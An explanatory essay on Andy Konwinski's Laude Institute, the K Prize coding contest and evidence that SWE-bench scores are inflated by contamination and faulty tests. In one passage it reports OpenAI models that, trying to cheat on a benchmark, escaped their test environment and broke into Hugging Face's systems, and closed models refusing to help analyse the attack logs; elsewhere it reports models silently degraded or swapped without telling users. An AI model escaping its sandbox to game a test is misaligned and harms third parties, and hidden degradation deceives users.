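# The Laude Institute on AI benchmarks, contamination and open evaluation

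## What do Andy Konwinski and the Laude Institute argue about AI benchmarks and open models?

The Laude Institute is a US nonprofit that gives computer scientists money and hands-on help to turn research into software people use. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, launched it on 23 June 2025 and pledged $100 million of his own money. Konwinski thinks scores on popular AI tests are misleading when the questions have ended up in the models' training data. He also thinks advanced AI, including the tests used to guide it, should be developed in the open rather than inside a few companies. The two views are independent, and Konwinski's reasons for connecting them have changed since he first did so in December 2024.

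In the launch letter, *Hello, world*, Konwinski (2025) described the Institute as a nonprofit whose operating arm is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. He wrote that this arrangement lets the Institute move quickly and pay enough to compete for staff. David Patterson, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, chairs the board, which includes Jeff Dean of Google and Joelle Pineau of the AI company Cohere. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) traced the project to a decline in publishing by technology companies, which had hired many academics on the understanding that they could keep writing papers.

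Evaluation is a small part of what the Institute funds. McKay reports in *Databricks Co-founder Launches Laude Institute, Stakes His Own $100 Million* that its flagship grant provides $3 million a year for an AI systems lab at the University of California, Berkeley. Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026) names eight teams that each received $250,000 to compete for a $10 million lab. Their themes are science, healthcare, civic discourse and retraining workers. Benchmarks feature in Slingshots, a separate programme of fast grants, and in a contest that is older than the Institute.

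### Benchmarks, and how one SWE-bench task works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The comparison assumes that the tasks are new to every system. But models learn from text and code that their developers collect from the internet, and if that data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, a model can score well by remembering them. This is called contamination, which Albergotti (2024), in *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*, likened to "giving someone the answers to a test before they take it". A separate problem is saturation, when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Contamination can cause early saturation, but models may also have become good at the tasks, and the score alone does not show which has happened.

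Konwinski's argument centres on SWE-bench, a benchmark made up of real repair jobs from public software projects. A task might begin when a user of Django, a toolkit for building websites, finds that a date filter drops the last day of each month. The user would report the bug as an "issue" on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. A volunteer would then submit a fix as a pull request, meaning a proposed change to the code, and the project would accept it.

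SWE-bench turns that history into a test. The model receives the user's report and the project's code without the volunteer's fix. It has to find the fault, which may involve several files, and answer with a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, as *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) describes. The scoring software applies the patch and runs the issue's test cases in a Docker environment, a sealed-off copy of a computer system that starts in the same state every time. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), the result depends on whether the edited code passes those tests. The patch's style and its similarity to the volunteer's fix do not affect the score.

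*SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) collects 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python software projects. Claude 2, the best model tested, solved 1.96% of them. More than half the tasks come from two well-known projects, with 850 from Django and 386 from the mathematics library SymPy, according to a breakdown given by the software developer Willison (2026). Some tasks had vague descriptions or tests that demanded one overly specific answer, so OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged clear and solvable. The review did not address contamination, since the 500 tasks come from the same public pool.

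### The argument in December 2024

In December 2024, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Konwinski announced the K Prize, which offered $1 million for an open model that could solve 90% of a new set of SWE-bench-style tasks. In a post on his personal site, he called SWE-bench his favourite benchmark and praised it for being hard and using real data, but gave two reasons to distrust its scores. First, its makers publish the test set, so anyone who submits a system to the public ranking can train on the answers. Second, the issues and fixes come from public GitHub projects, on which most models train extensively, so models could have seen them even if the test set had been private.

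The second reason carries more weight, because it requires no bad faith. A developer who never looks at SWE-bench can still feed a model the accepted fix to a Django issue along with the rest of Django. Konwinski did not claim to have measured the effect. He called contamination likely, and wrote that he had always wondered how the ranking would change if the test set were not public. The contest was his way of finding out: the organisers would collect the tasks only after the deadline for submitting models. (The first winner solved 7.5%, as Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reported.)

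The prize was open only to open-source code and open-weight models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, anyone can download and run, even if the developer does not publish the training data. To explain this rule, Konwinski wrote that he loves the energy of people building on one another's work, and he recalled his time on Apache Spark, the open-source data-processing system that came out of Berkeley and led to Databricks. These reasons have little to do with measurement, so the position on benchmarks and open models began as two separate concerns in one contest, a worry about test validity and a fondness for open source.

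The two arguments also conflict a little. SWE-bench is exposed to contamination because its makers worked in the open, with public code and a public test set. Konwinski's contest required open models, but he avoided contamination by testing them on tasks that did not yet exist when they were submitted. The questions therefore could not be open until the models were in.

A week after the announcement, Konwinski told Albergotti that "Better benchmarks could be very much at the heart of better technology". The best score on the SWE-bench site was then 55%. He seems to see a benchmark as a goal for developers as well as a measurement, since in the same interview he said he wanted the money to get people to "stay up late" and to encourage smaller models. These two roles can conflict, because the more developers aim at a particular test, the more reason they have to train on anything that resembles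 it, and the less the score reflects how well their models do other work.

### From a test to a lever

When the Institute launched six months later, the emphasis had moved from the faults of benchmarks to how widely they were used. In his launch letter, Konwinski presented Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents that work through a computer's command line, as the model for the Institute's work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had cited it at the release of Claude 4, and Konwinski wrote that it had gone from idea to industry standard in 126 days. He did not discuss contamination in the letter, and his evidence of the benchmark's success was its use by a leading closed lab.

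The following June, Konwinski turned this into a strategy. Heath (2026), in *The fight to keep AI research in the open*, reported from a podcast interview that Konwinski does not expect open research to outspend the big labs. His bet is that people working in the open can own two things that shape the goals of model training: the benchmarks and the "context layers", roughly the software that determines what information a model has in front of it while it works. Heath is paraphrasing Konwinski, so the details may be inexact, but the mechanism is clear enough. Developers train models towards the tests on which others will judge them, so whoever writes those tests influences the models, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training one.

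How much influence this gives depends on who picks the tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, describe how models used to be compared mainly in peer-reviewed papers and are now compared mainly in press releases and company blog posts, where developers choose which benchmarks to highlight. Developers can ignore even an excellent benchmark from an independent group. Terminal-Bench gained its standing partly because Anthropic chose to mention it, and a lab can stop mentioning a benchmark when its new model does badly on it. To own a benchmark in Konwinski's sense, a group would also need some outside pressure on developers, such as buyers or regulators who ask for the score whether or not the developer volunteers it.

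### The July 2026 essay

On 30 June 2026 the Institute gathered AI researchers and executives at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, for a one-day meeting called Open Frontier. Heath (2026), who attended, wrote in *The AI frontier is closing* that the participants were preoccupied with talent, computing power and data concentrating in a few closed labs. Konwinski opened by telling them that the frontier "will not close on its own" and that it closes through decisions made by people like them. The next day he published *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the fullest statement of the case for openness.

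Konwinski argues that people consider the danger of AI misuse but overlook the danger of concentrating control. If a handful of companies control the strongest systems, they also decide who may do research on them, which lines of research are allowed and how much the public gets to see. He acknowledges that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that anyone who takes this seriously will be tempted to restrict access to a few.

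His example is a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. In Heath's account, Anthropic's Fable model passed certain requests, including anything that looked like AI research, to the weaker Opus model without telling the user. Konwinski does not spell out what this means for evaluation, but an outside tester who sent such requests could have recorded a score for the wrong model without being able to notice. That particular error cannot happen with downloaded weights, because the tester runs the model.

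The essay's central argument rests on defining safety as "error correction." Konwinski argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because capable people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If AI poses risks to the whole human species, he wants more of the best researchers looking for mistakes, but at present they can reach the strongest systems only by joining a lab. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, which universities cannot afford. Konwinski therefore proposes a "research commons", a shared institution with enough computing power, access to state-of-the-art models and staff to work at the frontier. Public money, philanthropy and willing companies would support it.

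Konwinski mentions evaluation at the end of this argument, as one item in a list. He concedes that the commons would never match the budgets of the largest labs, but argues that scarcity could push it towards architectures, alignment techniques (ways of making a model behave as its developers intend) and evaluations that "frontier labs may overlook". He does not return to contamination, and he does not say which evaluations the labs are missing or why. One possible reason is that a company has little to gain from building a test that its own product fails, but the essay largely leaves readers to work out how open institutions would lead to better tests.

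### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open models is that once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot cut off an abusive user or repair a safeguard, as a company can when it serves a model from its own computers. Amodei has repeatedly argued that developers can neither revoke nor update released weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up behind open models* (2026).

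Hardly anyone disputes that open-weight models are difficult to control after release. More than 200 companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July in favour of open-weight models, which acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by IISD (2026), also concludes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

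The dispute is over whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights. The letter's signatories hold that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. An incident that same month illustrated their argument. According to Axios, OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so its staff used open models that they could run themselves. Three days after the letter, Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that biology may differ from software, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to roll out. Anthropic asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but not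 for a ban on open weights.

Amodei's point is a serious problem for the idea of safety as error correction, which works where people can withdraw a bad part or a bad drug after finding the fault. Thousands of people can find a fault in released weights, and it can still remain in every copy. Konwinski does not answer this directly, but his position is compatible with it. The essay's subtitle rules out "openness at all costs", and he asks for a well-funded commons with access to strong models, which is a weaker demand than publishing the weights of every model. He had been blunter in December 2025, when he included "open-weight models" in a short list of what opening the frontier means.

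The objection also does little to weaken Konwinski's case about benchmarks, because it applies to the release of very capable models. Someone who fully accepts it can still want contamination-free tests and published methods for running them.

Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez proposed a middle position in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* in June 2026. They think each side is right about the danger it fears. They argue that labs have a real safety case but also profit from rules that keep competitors out, so nobody should take their policy advice at face value. They also argue that campaigning for open weights does not solve the problem, because few organisations can pay for a state-of-the-art open model and nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on one after release. They doubt that the US government would permit such a release, given that it was already restricting some closed models that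 had safeguards. Weaker open models would be safe enough, they think, but would leave power with the labs.

They want nonprofit institutions "between secrecy and unrestricted release", with the money and skill to do frontier research themselves. Trusted outsiders might, for example, get secure access to a model's internals without the weights becoming public. They criticize current evaluation more sharply than Konwinski's essay does. When outside groups test a lab's model, the lab still decides who gets in and when, what the testers may examine and how much of the result the public sees. Such audits can support a particular safety claim, they write, but do not build up public knowledge. They also use medicine as an analogy, but draw a different lesson from it. Companies develop drugs, while regulators and outside researchers share in validating them. Their version of the analogy seems stronger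 because it explains who acts when someone finds an error.

Funding is the weak spot in Asawa and Gonzalez's proposal. They acknowledge that the frontier labs started with similar ideals and adopted commercial structures when costs rose. Their remedy is permanent backing from government, industry and philanthropists, which is a lot to assume. They also have ties to Konwinski, whom they thank for comments on drafts, and Gonzalez is one of the leaders of the Berkeley lab that the Institute funds. Their essay came out before his, and the two are similar enough that "middle position" also describes the view Konwinski had reached by July.

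### Konwinski, the Institute and the money

Almost all of these statements are Konwinski's own. He published the K Prize post six months before the Institute existed, and he put up the prize money himself. But four of the five colleagues he thanked for setting up the contest became the Institute's co-founders, and the fifth, Alex Shaw, joined its founding technical staff. The Institute now lists the K Prize and Terminal-Bench among the projects it helped to ship.

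The Institute itself has said much less. On its current page, it describes itself as working through "open publication, open source, and open discourse", but the page does not mention benchmarks or contamination. The closest it comes to a position is in *Inside Laude Lounge @ NeurIPS 2025* (Karutis, 2025), an account on its site of three days of talks at the conference. It says "Evaluation is breaking down" and calls benchmarks brittle and increasingly easy to overfit, meaning that developers can tune a model to the test without making it better at the work. But this appears under the heading "What we heard", as a summary of what visitors said. We can infer fairly safely that the Institute as a body objects to contaminated benchmarks, but only from the projects it backs.

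Konwinski has commercial interests in the outcome of these arguments. Besides his two companies, he is a partner in Laude Ventures, an investment fund he announced in December 2024. *Laude Ventures* (Konwinski, 2024) lists Patterson and Dean among the fund's investors, and both later joined the Institute's board. His two partners in the fund, Pete Sonsini and Andrew Krioukov, became founding advisers to the Institute.

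Laude Ventures has invested in LMArena, which runs public leaderboards where users compare models' answers and vote, and which sells evaluations to AI companies. The fund took part in LMArena's $100 million seed round in 2025, at a valuation Verdict reported as $600 million, and invested again in January 2026, when the valuation reached $1.7 billion, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). A month before the second round, Konwinski wrote in signed notes on the Institute's site that LMArena "showed us that human preference data can be a powerful signal". A company that sells fresh human judgements stands to gain when people trust fixed test sets less, so his opinion of leaderboards is weaker evidence than his argument about SWE-bench, which anyone can check against the public code.

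Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Firms that sell infrastructure do better when there are more models, while labs that sell access to closed models have more to lose. Databricks, Perplexity and Arena (formerly LMArena) signed the July letter, but the Laude Institute did not.

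## How did the K Prize test models on problems they could not have seen?

The K Prize organisers kept the test out of the models' training data by collecting the problems after entries closed. Entrants had to submit by 12 March 2025 and could not change their entries for the next three months, while the organisers collected newly reported issues from GitHub. Kaggle, a Google-owned company that hosts machine learning contests, then ran the entries on those issues, and the winner solved 9 of 120.

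Konwinski wanted scores for AI coding systems that cheating could not inflate. He also hoped the contest would set an example for other benchmark makers and encourage progress on open models. He chose a contest because he had seen the Netflix Prize, an earlier $1 million competition built on real data, inspire his friend Matei Zaharia to create Apache Spark. The first entrant to reach 90% would get $1 million, Albergotti reported, and the top entry would get at least $50,000 whatever its score. The prizes rose with the scores, so the total pool could range from $100,000 to $1,225,000.

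### From submission to score

Each entry combined an open-weight model with open-source code that gave the model the issue, let it search the project and turned its answer into a patch. Entrants could train their own model or build on an existing one. When submissions closed, Konwinski wrote in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that 616 teams had entered. Kaggle's leaderboard was still provisional, and he said the organisers would now collect the test set "to figure out real scores".

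Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, two of the makers of SWE-bench, advised Konwinski's team as it adapted the software they use to find suitable repairs on GitHub. The new tasks therefore had the same basic form as those in SWE-bench.

Suppose a Django user reported a bug on 2 April 2025 and a volunteer fixed it two weeks later. A model frozen on 12 March cannot have trained on the report, the fix or the tests, so nobody has to inspect the training data or take the developer's word for it. A hidden test set offers less protection because its questions already exist and can leak. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes. A few teams gained an advantage by finding a research paper that described the test data, including summary statistics and a graph.

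Even though the entries were frozen, one with internet access could have looked up the answers. A SWE-bench task needs an accepted fix, so the fixes were already on GitHub when Kaggle ran the entries. Kaggle prevents such lookups by running submitted models on isolated machines without network access.

### Why the models had to be open

Konwinski said he admitted only open models because he was enthusiastic about open source, and Albergotti adds that Konwinski wanted to encourage independent developers. The rule also helped keep the test questions secret. A closed model runs on its maker's computers, so a tester has to send the questions there. Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it "over the wire" to a model. Many AI companies let customers turn off prompt logging, but the tester still has to trust the company to keep that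 policy and everyone who handles the data to follow it without error. An entry running on an offline Kaggle machine cannot send the questions to its maker.

This benefit is smaller than it sounds for a contest that collects new questions each time. A company that saw the questions during the test could train its next model on them, but its current model's answers would stand. The greater difficulty with a closed model is that its maker can change it at any time, and an outsider has no sure way to confirm that the model answering in June is the one submitted in March. If the organisers download the weights, they hold the entry themselves and its maker can't change it.

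Sculley and colleagues worked at Kaggle, and their paper recommends the kind of contest that Kaggle hosts. Their enthusiasm for competitions should therefore carry somewhat less weight, but the argument about sending questions to a company does not depend on who makes it.

### What a model could still know

The deadline rules out training on the test issues and their fixes, but not familiarity with the same repositories. An entry could have trained on all of Django's code and thousands of its old bug reports, up to the day of submission. It might then have learned which file handles date filters and how the project's volunteers usually write tests.

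Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. A human maintainer has the same knowledge, and it makes a coding assistant more useful on Django. But the score will overstate how well the assistant would do on a company's private code, which it has never seen.

Sculley and colleagues want evaluators to meet a stricter standard, under which no test task closely resembles anything the model has already seen. They present the K Prize as an example of leak-proof design, but a cut-off date does not meet that standard, because a bug reported in April can be a near copy of one that the same project fixed the year before. An entrant could also have cheated by finding real bugs before the deadline, training a model on the fixes, and reporting the bugs afterwards in the hope that the organisers would pick them, though this was unlikely to work.

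Each test set is good for only one use. The 120 issues and their fixes were public by the time of the result, so any model trained since may have learned from them. Sculley and colleagues accept this limitation. They think evaluators who must choose between a test that resists leaks and one that others can reproduce should choose the one that resists leaks, and that a score is best read as a result from one point in time.

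### The first result

Konwinski had promised to name winners on 11 June 2025, but he announced the result on 24 July. Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, an engineer in Brazil who worked alone, won first place and $50,000. Konwinski wrote that the entry "correctly closed 9 out of 120 github issues", in a post reproduced in ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%* (2025). It would have needed to close 108 to win the $1 million.

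Nine out of 120 is 7.5%, so the published figure is the plain share of issues solved. The SWE-bench site reports the same quantity as "% Resolved", so the two percentages are comparable in that narrow sense.

Konwinski's posts do not give the formula Kaggle used to rank entries or specify whether a wrong patch scored lower than no patch. A penalty would affect the comparison with SWE-bench, even though the published figure counts only successes, because it would change which issues an agent should attempt. Suppose a correct patch earned one point, a wrong one lost a point and a skipped issue scored zero. An agent should then submit a patch only when it was more likely than not to be right. An agent that could have fixed fifteen issues by attempting all 120 might attempt only twelve and fix nine. On SWE-bench, where the score is the share of issues solved, a wrong patch scores the same as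 a blank, so the agent should always try. If Kaggle did penalize wrong patches, 7.5% understates what the winning system could have done under SWE-bench's rule.

The sample is also small. If the 120 issues are treated as a random draw, a standard 95% confidence interval around 9 successes runs from about 4% to 14%. Luck probably helped the winner a little, since it was the best of several hundred entries.

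### Does a low score show contamination?

When Konwinski announced the result, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 75%, according to ITC.ua. Contamination may not explain the whole gap between that score and the K Prize's 7.5%, because the top models had not entered the contest. Digital Watch wrongly reported that "top AI models" had solved just 7.5% of the tasks. Konwinski said that the large labs would have got different results with their biggest models. He liked the contest's limited computing power because it favoured smaller and more open models.

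People discussing the rules online in December 2024 put the limits at four Nvidia L4 graphics cards and roughly four to six minutes per issue. Together the cards have 96 gigabytes of memory, and the largest open-weight models of the time needed several times that. Agents on SWE-bench's public ranking had no such limits and could spend much longer reading code, running tests and revising their patches.

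Age also affects the comparison, because the entries dated from March at the latest, while the 75% was the best score anyone had reached by July. The top score on the SWE-bench site had been 55% the previous December, so a few months made a large difference. Small open models have also improved since. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* reports 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified for an open model with 32 billion parameters, after further training on records of coding agents at work. Some of that score could come from contamination, because the test is public, but the K Prize result is still too old to show what small open models can do now.

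The choice of tasks may matter even more. ITC.ua gives the best score on the full SWE-bench as 34%, which is 41 points below the best score on Verified. Exposure to the answers cannot easily explain this gap, because Verified is a subset of the full benchmark and both had been public for a long time. Part of the gap must come from the human review that removed vague and unfair tasks from Verified, and part from different systems appearing on the two rankings. If the K Prize issues had no comparable review, the 34% is the better comparison, and using it removes more than half of the apparent drop before contamination is considered.

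The organisers also had only three months of new issues to choose from, whereas SWE-bench draws on years of project history. They may have had to turn to other repositories or accept less tidy tasks. If just 13 of the 120 tasks had tests that no reasonable fix could pass, no one could have won the 90% prize.

### How to separate contamination from difficulty

A low score on new issues can mean that the model had memorised the old ones or that the new ones are harder. Telling these apart requires testing at least two models on both sets. The numbers in this example are invented.

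| | Old issues | New issues | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained before either set existed | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Model B, trained after the old set appeared | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

Model A cannot have seen either set, so its 10-point drop measures how much harder the new issues are. Model B drops by 25 points. If the new issues are harder for B by the same 10 points, the other 15 are an estimate of contamination:

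(60 − 35) − (30 − 20) = 15.

On this estimate, Model B would have scored 45% on the old issues if it had not seen them. It is still the better model, but its lead over Model A on the old set shrinks from 30 points to 15.

This estimate assumes that the difficulty gap, in percentage points, is the same for both models, but other assumptions are also reasonable. Model A solved a third fewer of the new issues than of the old ones. If the greater difficulty reduces every model's successes by a third, an uncontaminated Model B that scores 35% on the new issues should score 52.5% on the old ones. The same four scores then give a contamination estimate of 7.5 points, half the first estimate.

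Tests that require details the issue never mentions also complicate the comparison. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models which saw the problems in training are more likely to pass such tests, because they have the missing information. An old task of this kind is then easy for a contaminated model and nearly impossible for a clean one, while a new one is nearly impossible for both. To compare ability, an evaluator would want to remove these tasks from both sets. If they are left in, the contamination estimate depends heavily on how many of them the old set contains.

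The K Prize result gives only one of the four scores in the table, that of a small open system on new issues. The 75% on SWE-bench Verified is a score on old issues, but it comes from a different and probably much larger system. There is also no Model A, and one would be hard to find because most of SWE-bench's fixes had been on GitHub for more than a year before any model could solve many of the tasks.

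Kaggle's provisional leaderboard offers a better starting point because it has scores for the same entries from before the organisers collected the new issues. Comparing each entry's provisional and final scores would hold the model fixed, though a drop could still come from harder issues or from entrants tuning their systems to the provisional tasks. Running the frozen entries on SWE-bench Verified, with the same hardware and time limit, would have been more informative and required few extra resources. Answering Konwinski's original question about the SWE-bench ranking would have required running the ranked systems on his test.

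### What happened to the $1 million

Konwinski intended the first contest to be one of several. When it closed, he called it "round 1", repeated his $1 million pledge, and wrote that his team was already working on the next phase. After the July result, Digital Watch reported that the $1 million was still available.

There is no clear record of a second round, of anyone winning the $1 million, or of Konwinski withdrawing it, so it is unclear whether the offer still stands. In a second round, the organisers could have rerun the first round's entries on the newer issues. If those entries scored about the same as before, the two sets of issues were probably about equally hard, and a higher score from a new entry would be good evidence of progress.

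## Does the evidence on SWE-bench and lab-reported scores support the argument?

Later evidence confirms Konwinski's suspicion that AI models have seen SWE-bench answers in training, but nobody has shown how many points this adds to their scores. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and recommended that other developers stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

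### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share of faulty tasks may be higher because the audit left out the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide from a research group that runs its own tests of models, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

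In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that weren't in the issue.

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and this detail must have come from its training.

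To test other companies' models as well as its own, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw details out of each model, while another model checked that it had not revealed too much. Given part of a sentence about a Django login issue, GPT-5.2 produced the accepted fix, including a check for a missing password that was not in the hint. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and its fix from the task's ID alone.

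The Claude example is weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and some code from the astronomy library Astropy, but the fix deleted those lines, so a model taking the test would find them in the project's code anyway. The answer suggests that Claude had memorised Astropy's source code, which is less damaging than memorising the fix.

OpenAI chose these examples and did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so the probes show that the models had seen some answers, but not how many.

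### A bad test and a leaked answer

A task from the mathematics library SymPy shows how the two faults differ. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it overlooked zero. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` asks for the solutions of

x⁵ ≡ 17 × 17 (mod 17).

Since 17 × 17 divides evenly by 17, the required remainder is 0. So x = 0 is a solution, but the function did not return it.

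The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues with the same function and extended it to moduli that are not prime. SWE-bench Verified shows the model only the report about zero, but its tests cover all three issues. OpenAI often saw models fix the reported bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

This test would be unfair even if no model had been trained on SymPy. Contamination is a separate fault that makes this one worse, because a model that has memorised the pull request can reproduce the changes nobody asked for. It can then score higher than a model that is better at programming. Correcting the tests would allow a fix that makes only the requested changes to pass, but a memorised fix would still pass too.

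Newer models pass most of the faulty tasks. Results by difficulty from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, imply that Claude Opus 5 solved about 484 of the 500 tasks. Even if all of its failures were among the 82 faulty tasks, it passed about 66 that OpenAI's reviewers thought nearly impossible. The obvious explanation is that the model memorized the solutions, though it may also be good at guessing how maintainers write code, and the reviewers may have been too pessimistic.

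### The same models on three benchmarks

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, looked for signs that models remembered the benchmark by withholding almost all the information needed to fix an issue. They showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the text of the issue and asked them to name the files the fix would change, but not to write the fix. In a second version of the same task, they added a list of the project's files.

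They used all 500 Verified tasks, 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and two batches from SWE-rebench, a refreshed benchmark. The SWE-rebench issues were newer than the models' training data. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with only the issue text:

| Benchmark | Found every edited file | Found at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.2% | 71.0% |
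| BeetleBox | 12.0% | 44.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 19.3% | 38.5% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 8.0% | 30.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues say the models did almost 6 times better on SWE-bench Verified than on BeetleBox, and about 3 times better than on SWE-rebench. Both figures come from the column for finding every file. The first ratio is a little over 5, and the second holds only for the January issues.

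These multiples probably exaggerate the effect of memory, because finding every file is harder when a fix touches several, as BeetleBox fixes seem to do more often. When Claude 3.5 was given the list of files, it found at least one correct file for 69% of BeetleBox issues but every correct file for only 21%, compared with 84% and 76% on Verified. Finding at least one correct file should be easier on benchmarks whose fixes touch more files, yet Verified still leads on that measure by 26 points or more when the file names are hidden. This lead depends on hiding the names. When Claude 3.5 could see them, it found at least one correct file for 87% of the January SWE-rebench issues, slightly more than on Verified.

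A programmer who knows Django can guess where its login code is without having seen the fix, so the researchers go too far in calling the task "logically impossible" with so little information. Models may know Django and SymPy, the source of most SWE-bench tasks, better than they know BeetleBox's projects. The experiment is good evidence that models are unusually familiar with SWE-bench's projects, but weaker evidence that they remember particular answers. OpenAI's probes provide evidence that models remember the answers to at least a few tasks.

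### What fresh tasks can prove

SWE-rebench, run by the cloud company Nebius, automates the kind of collection that the K Prize organisers did once. Its software, described in *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), gathers GitHub issues whose accepted fixes also add or change tests. A language model reads the project's files and writes installation instructions. The software then runs the tests with and without the fix, and keeps a task only if at least one test fails without the fix and every such test passes with it. The first collection produced 21,336 tasks from about 450,000 pull requests.

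The operators use a smaller selection for the benchmark and run every model five times in the same simple harness. They compare each issue's date with the model's release date and mark any score that contamination could have affected. In 2025 they also ran several open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, which gives the comparison that the K Prize lacked:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New issues, March–April 2025 |
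|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Harder tasks could explain why every model did worse on the new issues. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 are a more useful comparison, because the later one gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and nothing on the new issues. Contamination would produce that pattern, and so would tuning the model to SWE-bench. But the evidence is weak, because the later version gained 2.6 points on a batch of issues from January 2025.

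SWE-rebench probably also has more flawed tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that automatic collection lets in some tasks that nobody could solve from the issue alone, which lowers scores. They trained a model to label unclear issues and unfair tests, but it was right about the tests only 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. On issue clarity, it scored 79%, no better than always giving the more common answer.

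The February 2026 results in SWE-rebench (2026) cover 57 issues. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and GLM-5, an open-weight model, scored 62.8%. With so few issues, each score has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the ranking of the top models means little. The collection keeps growing, and in June *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) put the public set at 860 tasks.

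The best score on Verified that February was about 16 points higher than Claude's 65.3%, but a gap of that size does not prove contamination. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on SWE-rebench's January issues and 58.5% on its February issues. Besides using new issues, the operators had removed an 80-step limit and begun telling models the names of functions that some tests call. If such changes can move one model's score by 20 points, they can also account for a 16-point gap between two benchmarks.

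### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for Verified in February 2026 and retracted the recommendation in July. The data company Scale AI made Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. When OpenAI first probed it, contamination was rarer than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

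OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Software had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

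*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it includes tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Its engineers considered such tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Pro's scores can therefore be too high as well as too low.

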